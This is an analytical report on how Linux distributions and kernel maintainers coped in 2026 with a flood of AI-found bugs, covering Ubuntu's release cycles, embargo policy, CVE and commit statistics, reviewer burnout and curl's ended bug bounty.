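Distributions can reduce the delay by releasing kernels more often or by protecting users while they wait. For Copy Fail, Canonical did both. Its *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) announced an early start to the cycle on 3 May and an interim update that disabled the faulty part of the kernel. Microsoft planned to send its fix for WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, with its regular updates on 12 May, nearly two weeks after the exploit appeared.

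Some Ubuntu users complained about how long the next fixes took. In the forum thread *Ubuntu 26.04 Kernel Security Updates Delay*, one user wrote that Debian and Fedora had already fixed Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, and a paying customer called Canonical's response "woefully inadequate". Another user replied that the fixes were already in testing and that Canonical had published a simple workaround. This was true, but only users who had read about the workaround could apply it.

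At the time, Canonical ran a four-week cycle for regular updates and a two-week cycle for critical and high-severity security fixes. Canonical's *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement* explains that it adopted this arrangement because urgent vulnerabilities kept disrupting its earlier three-week cycle. In September 2026 it announced a single two-week cycle for all updates, with a new cycle starting each week. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* presents this as a response to the growth of "AI-driven CVEs". Passages quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) also blame the kernel project's habit of assigning CVE numbers to almost any bug.

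*Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the cycle works. Canonical gathers fixes until a cutoff date. It spends the first week building the kernels and checking that they start, then puts them in a public area called -proposed. In the second week it tests them on certified hardware and then releases them. A fix therefore takes two weeks to reach users if it just makes the cutoff, and three if it just misses it.

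Canonical's new schedule helps most with fixes that nobody has recognised as urgent, because these used to go through the four-week cycle, while urgent fixes already had a two-week one. This is useful because severity scores are a poor guide to which fixes are urgent. If Canonical had used the new schedule in April, and the Copy Fail fix had reached its kernel tree within a week of the merge, Ubuntu users could have had the fix by about 22 April, a week before the exploit, even if nobody had noticed its importance.

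Two weeks is still far too long for a fix like the one for ssh-keysign-pwn, because attackers may have an exploit within hours. Administrators can install kernels from -proposed about a week earlier, but that still takes days. Canonical also won't have finished testing those kernels, and a faulty one can stop a server from starting.

Canonical also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a vulnerability's disclosure, if a safe one exists, and this may matter more in these cases than its other promise. Turning off an obscure feature is much quicker than testing a whole kernel, but some programs may need the feature. People discussing Copy Fail found that disk-encryption software and Firefox used the affected part of the kernel, although neither failed in early tests without it.

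### What a secret fix would have changed

The rule that AI-found bugs are public would have made little difference to Copy Fail. Developers were already discussing it on a public list four days after Lee's report, and the fix was public five days after that. Users were then exposed for at least four weeks because the fix hadn't reached them, and the rule doesn't affect that delay.

Dirty Frag and ssh-keysign-pwn are stronger evidence that a public fix can hurt users, since in both cases the fix led to exploits before most distributions could respond. They are also evidence against the embargoes people tried. In each case, the finder told distributions only after the fix was public, which the linux-distros list encourages through its policy of waiting for a fix. List members were therefore keeping quiet about a bug that outsiders could already study.

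An embargo works better if it also covers the fix. Qualys tried this with its AppArmor vulnerabilities in February and March, and wrote afterwards that telling linux-distros was "clearly beneficial", because distributions reviewed and tested the patches and prepared their updates in advance. But the company found the policies of linux-distros and the kernel's security team so hard to reconcile that it said it would deal only with the security team from then on, although it wrote to linux-distros again in May.

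The kernel's usual seven-day embargo limit also gives Canonical only half the time it needs for a normal release. A longer embargo would let distributions finish testing but would leave everyone unprotected for longer if an attacker had found the same bug. That risk is higher for AI-found bugs, although the published timelines for Copy Fail list no finder outside Theori.

In that case, a private warning after the merge would have had less of a downside, because the fix was already public and the warning would not have delayed it. The linux-distros list makes an exception for kernel bugs with public fixes if the security team has handled them recently. Theori could have written to the list on 15 April and still published on 29 April, within the list's 14-day limit, giving distributions two weeks to prepare their updates. Under the kernel's policy, only the researcher will send such a warning,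 but Solar Designer didn't blame researchers for skipping this step, since both groups' instructions make it difficult and somewhat discouraging.

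## What has happened to maintainers' workload since May 2026

Since May, the kernel's developers have merged more changes with each release. It is much harder to tell whether the security list has become easier to run, because the security team has not published a count of its reports since the spring. News stories often use CVE or commit counts instead, but these can change for reasons that have little to do with how many emails there are to answer.

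### Reports, bugs, CVEs and commits

Suppose six people each report the same bug to the security list. A maintainer fixes it with three commits, and the CVE team later assigns one CVE number, or none if it sees no effect on security. Another developer renames a function in 50 drivers, which can add 50 commits without a bug, a report or a CVE.

| Measure | Public count | What it can show | What it leaves out |
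|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the security list | Only Tarreau's rough estimates from the spring | The load on the security team | Reports that go only to maintainers or public lists |
| Distinct AI-found bugs | None for the whole kernel | How fast people are finding new bugs | How many people reported each one |
| CVEs | Complete | How many fixes might matter for security | How serious the bugs are and when people found them |
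| Commits | Complete | How many changes developers merged | Rejected patches, and the time each review took |

The words "completely overwhelmed" come from Jakub Kicinski, who was writing about networking patches for version 7.3. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* instead uses them to describe maintainers dealing with CVEs. Kicinski estimated that AI had prompted between a third and half of the 648 patches, or about 216 to 324, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications. Many would never get a CVE number, and all of them could have reached him without anyone writing to the security list.

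Nobody counts distinct AI-found bugs across the kernel, but one team's results suggest there are many. Tan (2026), in *[RFC] VEGA* wrote in July that an AI tool called VEGA had found hundreds of valid kernel bugs since February. Its developers didn't want to annoy maintainers with so many reports, so they started by fixing as many bugs as they could themselves, with help from students. At the spring rate of five to ten reports a day, 200 reports from this team would have matched 20 to 40 days of the security list's traffic.

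Tan asked for comments on a process modelled on syzbot, Google's automated kernel tester, which gives each bug it finds a public page. Similar pages for AI-found bugs would let people check whether someone had already found the same bug, and would provide the missing count.

CVE counts are exact, but their publication dates can mislead. On Sunday 19 July the CVE team published more than 400 at once, about a month's worth at the 2025 rate. Kroah-Hartman explained three days later that he had been far behind on reviews and had finally found time to work through the queue after six straight weeks of conferences and holidays. All of these CVEs had been waiting for weeks. A chart of CVEs by publication date would therefore show a spike in July that reflects his schedule more than that week's discoveries.

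### Bigger releases from August to November

Torvalds had suspected since the spring that releases would stay large. In *Linux 7.0* (Torvalds, 2026), his announcement of 12 April, he wrote that AI tools would probably keep finding obscure bugs and that this might be the "new normal" for a while. By August he no longer hedged, and TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that he called 7.2-rc6 the biggest sixth release candidate in years by number of commits. A week later, on 9 August, he said that he wasn't thrilled by the size of rc7 either, and that many of its fixes came from AI reviews.

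Release candidates should get smaller as a version nears completion, because there is less left to fix. By one count, 7.2-rc7 had more than 400 fixes from over 230 people, or fewer than two each on average. Torvalds described mostly tiny fixes spread all over the kernel, in a message quoted in Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*. A tiny fix can still take a while to review, since the maintainer has to understand the code around it, and someone who sends only one or two patches may need more help than a regular contributor.

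The number of contributors was already growing before May. *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025) reports 2,038 developers and 13,089 changes. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports 2,362 developers, easily a record, and 14,251 changes. The number of developers grew 16% between the two releases, but the number of changes grew only 9%.

In late August, Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of CVEs per release to advertise a talk. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 each. The figure rose to about 1,000 with 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2. Many headlines cited 2,000, which was a projection for 7.3, then unfinished.

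The graph counts the vulnerabilities that developers fixed in each version, many of them years old, so it doesn't show that version 7.2 is three times as dangerous as 6.19. When someone asked for a graph of when the bugs were introduced, Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, replied that version 5.15, from 2021, introduced the most. He joked that "some random tools got a bit better" at finding bugs. TechSpot reports that the great majority of the CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete code. Maintainers deleted some of that code earlier in the year, including all support for ISDN, an old standard for digital telephone lines.

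Torvalds released 7.3-rc2 on 6 September. A second release candidate is usually small because testers have only just begun to find bugs in the new code, but this one had 615 commits from 292 contributors (Constantin, 2026, *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*). Torvalds wrote, with a winking emoticon, that the size "might be just random" but that everyone would blame AI because it was easy to blame.

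Constantin pointed out that somebody could check by counting Assisted-by tags, but that nobody had published the number. Even a complete count would have missed handwritten patches for AI-found bugs, and TechRadar thinks those patches were the main cause of the large releases in August. Since October, when the maintainers stopped requiring the tag, a count would be even less informative.

The 7.4 merge window then broke the record. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that Phoronix, a Linux news site, had counted 19,671 commits by the morning of 1 November, a few hours before the window was due to close. That was about 50% more than the average of about 13,000 for the six windows from 6.15 to 7.0.

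| Version | Commits in the merge window | CVEs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | 13,229 | About 500, the average since 6.9 |
| 7.0 | 12,468 | About 1,000 |
| 7.1 | 13,963 | About 1,000 |
| 7.2 | 14,395 | More than 1,500 |
| 7.3 | 16,267 | 2,000 projected |
| 7.4 | 19,671 | No figure yet |

The number of CVEs roughly doubled between 6.19 and 7.0, although the merge window brought in slightly fewer commits. More of those commits fixed something that might matter for security. The merge windows didn't grow until later.

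### Why version 7.4 was so large

Rudra (2026) reports in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* that Torvalds attributes the window's size mainly to AI. Torvalds pointed to bug fixes and a growing number of patches that AI tools had suggested, though developers often end up rewriting those patches. He would rather get this work in the merge window than as late fixes, and he hoped the larger window meant that AI fixes were becoming an ordinary part of development.

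If he is right, the record is partly good news, because the same fixes would have been more disruptive in a late release candidate. The early evidence is mixed. Version 7.4-rc2 was also large, partly because of AI fixes and partly because Torvalds had been too busy to merge some code for rc1. On 16 November, LWN quoted him as saying rc3 "looks fairly normal", with many changes but mostly tiny patches.

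He also thought expectations about long-term support might have played a minor role. Developers keep fixing some versions of the kernel for years, and many people expect 7.4 to be one of them, so companies have a reason to hurry their code into it. A smaller merge window for 7.5 would therefore be hard to interpret, because people may have rushed to finish work for 7.4 even if AI tools are still producing as many patches as before.

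Automated clean-ups contributed too. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) mentions updates made with Coccinelle, a tool that finds a pattern in the code and changes every instance in the same way. It is unclear from the article whether these updates added to rc1 or rc2. Checking such a change usually takes much less work per line than checking a new feature, because a reviewer can look at the rule and a few examples.

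About a third of the lines in the 7.4 patch are in files that describe the registers in AMD graphics chips. Torvalds told people to ignore these files. Their size is a poor guide to their share of the 19,671 commits, since a single commit can add an enormous file.

None of these accounts estimates how many commits came from each cause. AI is probably the largest cause, because the merge windows have grown steadily since 7.1 and the other explanations apply mostly to 7.4. But not all of the roughly 6,000 extra commits are AI-written patches.

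### BPF catches up while Stoakes cuts back

In his message of 8 November, Torvalds said that Alexei Starovoitov, who leads BPF development, had told him that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds, quoted by Slashdot, thought this "sounds lovely if true". He didn't think most other areas had reached that point, but he saw it as a sign that the situation might be starting to improve.

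Starovoitov's claim is about a backlog, which shrinks only if developers fix bugs faster than new reports arrive. Neither he nor Torvalds gave figures, so BPF developers could be anywhere from barely reducing the backlog to nearly clearing it. BPF may also have had a head start, because it had AI reviews before Sashiko existed.

Clearing a backlog doesn't mean that maintainers are working less. In the example above, BPF's maintainers have to review 40 fixes a week, more than they would if they were falling behind. Their workload should drop only once the old bugs are gone and new reports have slowed down.

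In the same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, the memory-management developer who had objected to making Sashiko's reviews mandatory, told the kernel mailing list that he was cutting back. He wrote that because of the number of "AI-generated series", he no longer had the capacity to review patches outside the areas he maintains. He apologised and said he wanted a more manageable inbox. He told The Register that he had at first seen AI-generated work once a week, then daily, and that it now made up half of what he sees in review.

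He was talking about patches, not security reports, so his decision is no evidence that the security list was getting worse. It does show how work can shift to reviewers. A person with an AI tool can now send a fix along with a bug report, as Torvalds asked in May, but somebody still has to review the fix. The flow of fixes that helps BPF clear its backlog also adds to the workload of reviewers like Stoakes.

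His decision also makes more work for other developers, who must either review the patches he would have reviewed or merge them with less scrutiny. Memory management was already short of reviewers. He still reviews the parts he maintains, but subsystems that relied on his occasional help have lost it.

Maintainers spend some of the extra reviewing time on false findings. In *Citation Needed*, a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Tabba (2026) argues that Sashiko finds real bugs but sometimes invents details about how a processor works. Tabba cites the developer Marc Zyngier's complaint that such findings are close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them. Tabba thinks such a finding is worse than a missed bug. This seems too strong if the missed bug is a serious vulnerability, but it may well be true of the small bugs that account for most of the surge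 in reports.

### What happened when curl stopped paying for reports

Some other open-source projects responded to AI-generated reports by changing what they paid for. Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, at the end of January 2026, when the project's problem was false reports rather than duplicates. According to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026), fewer than 5% of the AI-generated submissions had been valid. MalwareTips' *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* also attributes the decision to AI slop.

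According to LWN, Stenberg explained that people used to put a lot of time and effort into finding something to report. AI removed most of that effort, but maintainers still have to assess the reports. A bounty makes the imbalance worse. If an AI-written report took ten minutes to produce and had a 1% chance of earning $1,000, sending it would be worth $10 on average, or $60 an hour, even though 99 of every 100 reports would waste somebody's time.

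AI Beat argues that the kernel's security list is different because it pays no bounty, so its reporters must have some other reason to write. That may explain why the kernel had less trouble with slop than curl did. Still, the list received several worthless reports a week in 2025, and then a large number of correct ones. Bounties make the problem worse, but it can arise without them because researchers also want credit and security companies want publicity for their tools.

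The reports to curl improved after the bounty ended, and by the spring Stenberg was complaining about volume and duplicates instead. In May the newsletter FAUN.dev reported that curl expected to confirm three times as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in any previous year. In a September discussion with Kroah-Hartman (posting as gregkh), Stenberg said that curl's CVE numbers were lower than the kernel's but showed the same trend.

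Better AI models are more likely than the end of the bounty to explain most of the improvement in reports. The kernel had no bounty, and its reports improved in the same way at about the same time. Ending the bounty may still have discouraged some of the worst submissions.

In late March 2026, HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme it runs and technology companies fund to reward people who find flaws in widely used open-source software. HackerOne said that AI had helped people find vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. This problem resembles the kernel's more than curl's original complaint did, because there would have been too few people to write and review the fixes even if every report had been correct and unique.

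### Whether the May rules helped the security list

In April, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/3] Documentation* wanted clearer instructions online quickly so that the security team could reduce its workload by referring senders of incomplete reports to them. When he posted the final version of the May rules, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v3 0/3] Documentation* suggested continuing with small improvements and watching what happened.

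The team hasn't published any figures on how the workload has changed since May. The most direct evidence is Tarreau's remark in November, reported by Rudra, that a "fair number" of reports to the list plainly came from people who had never read the guide. He didn't give a more precise proportion or say whether it had fallen over that time. The rules can do little about reporters who don't know about them, and six months later there were evidently still many such reporters.

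The November changes to the guide suggest the same thing. The team probably told newcomers to send one report and wait because some people were sending large batches, and set a seven-day deadline because some reporters were slow to answer. This is only weak evidence that the May rules had failed, because Tarreau had planned from the start to improve the guide in stages, and he described much of the November work as tidying up after six months of small edits.

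In July, about ten weeks after the rules took effect, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the number of AI-found issues was "only on the rise". He expected developers to need at least 18 months to catch up, which would be January 2028 at the earliest. He was talking about the kernel as a whole, so the security list's workload may still have eased somewhat.

The general rise in AI-found bugs also makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose the list received 50 reports a week in April and would have received 100 by November without the new rules, but received 60. The team would be busier and might conclude that the rules had failed, even though the rules were keeping out 40 reports a week. Something like this is plausible because the rise extends well beyond Linux. Microsoft fixed a record 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, according to The Register's report on Slashdot.

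If fewer reports did reach the list, some of the work moved elsewhere, as the team intended. Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH 1/3] Documentation*, argued for copying in the team less often because most groups of maintainers managed well without it.

Maintainers who receive reports directly lose the security team's filtering, but their work doesn't necessarily double, because the team used to forward most reports to them anyway. Suppose the team gets 40 reports a week, spends 15 minutes on each, rejects ten as duplicates or already fixed, and forwards the other 30. If all 40 go directly to maintainers, the team saves ten hours a week. The maintainers spend five more hours than before if each of the ten extra reports takes them half an hour, so the total work still falls by five hours.

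Handling reports in public could reduce that work, probably most in subsystems with active mailing lists and several maintainers. A subsystem with one part-time maintainer may have nobody else to notice a duplicate.

Networking struggled even though it has several maintainers. In the abstract for his 2026 talk to networking developers, Kroah-Hartman promised to discuss how to reduce their load and asked what the security team could do better, so the team evidently knew that the burden extended beyond its own list. Kicinski's complaint in August suggests that networking was still overloaded three months after the May rules. However, he was writing about patches, and AI tools would have prompted many of those under the old rules too.

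Kernel developers had a chance to compare experiences in October at the Linux Plumbers Conference in Prague. In *Linux CVEs, vulnerability management and agentic security workflows*, Melotti (2026) announced an informal session on sorting CVEs and described AI models as flooding maintainers with "increasingly better vulnerability reports". Engineers from Amazon Web Services were due to talk about handling the stream of CVEs on the company's own machines, according to the conference's *Kernel Summit Track* (2026). Both descriptions were written before the sessions and concern what happens after developers have fixed a bug. They suggest that the volume was still a problem in the autumn, but they don't support any conclusion about the reporting rules.

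Rudra expects a few more releases to show how well the November version of the rules works. The size of those releases won't show this, because a good rule could lead people to send more fixes and fewer bad reports. A weekly count from the security team would be much more useful, especially if it separated new bugs, duplicates and reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The count wouldn't need to reveal anything about the bugs themselves, but the team is busy and may not want the extra work.
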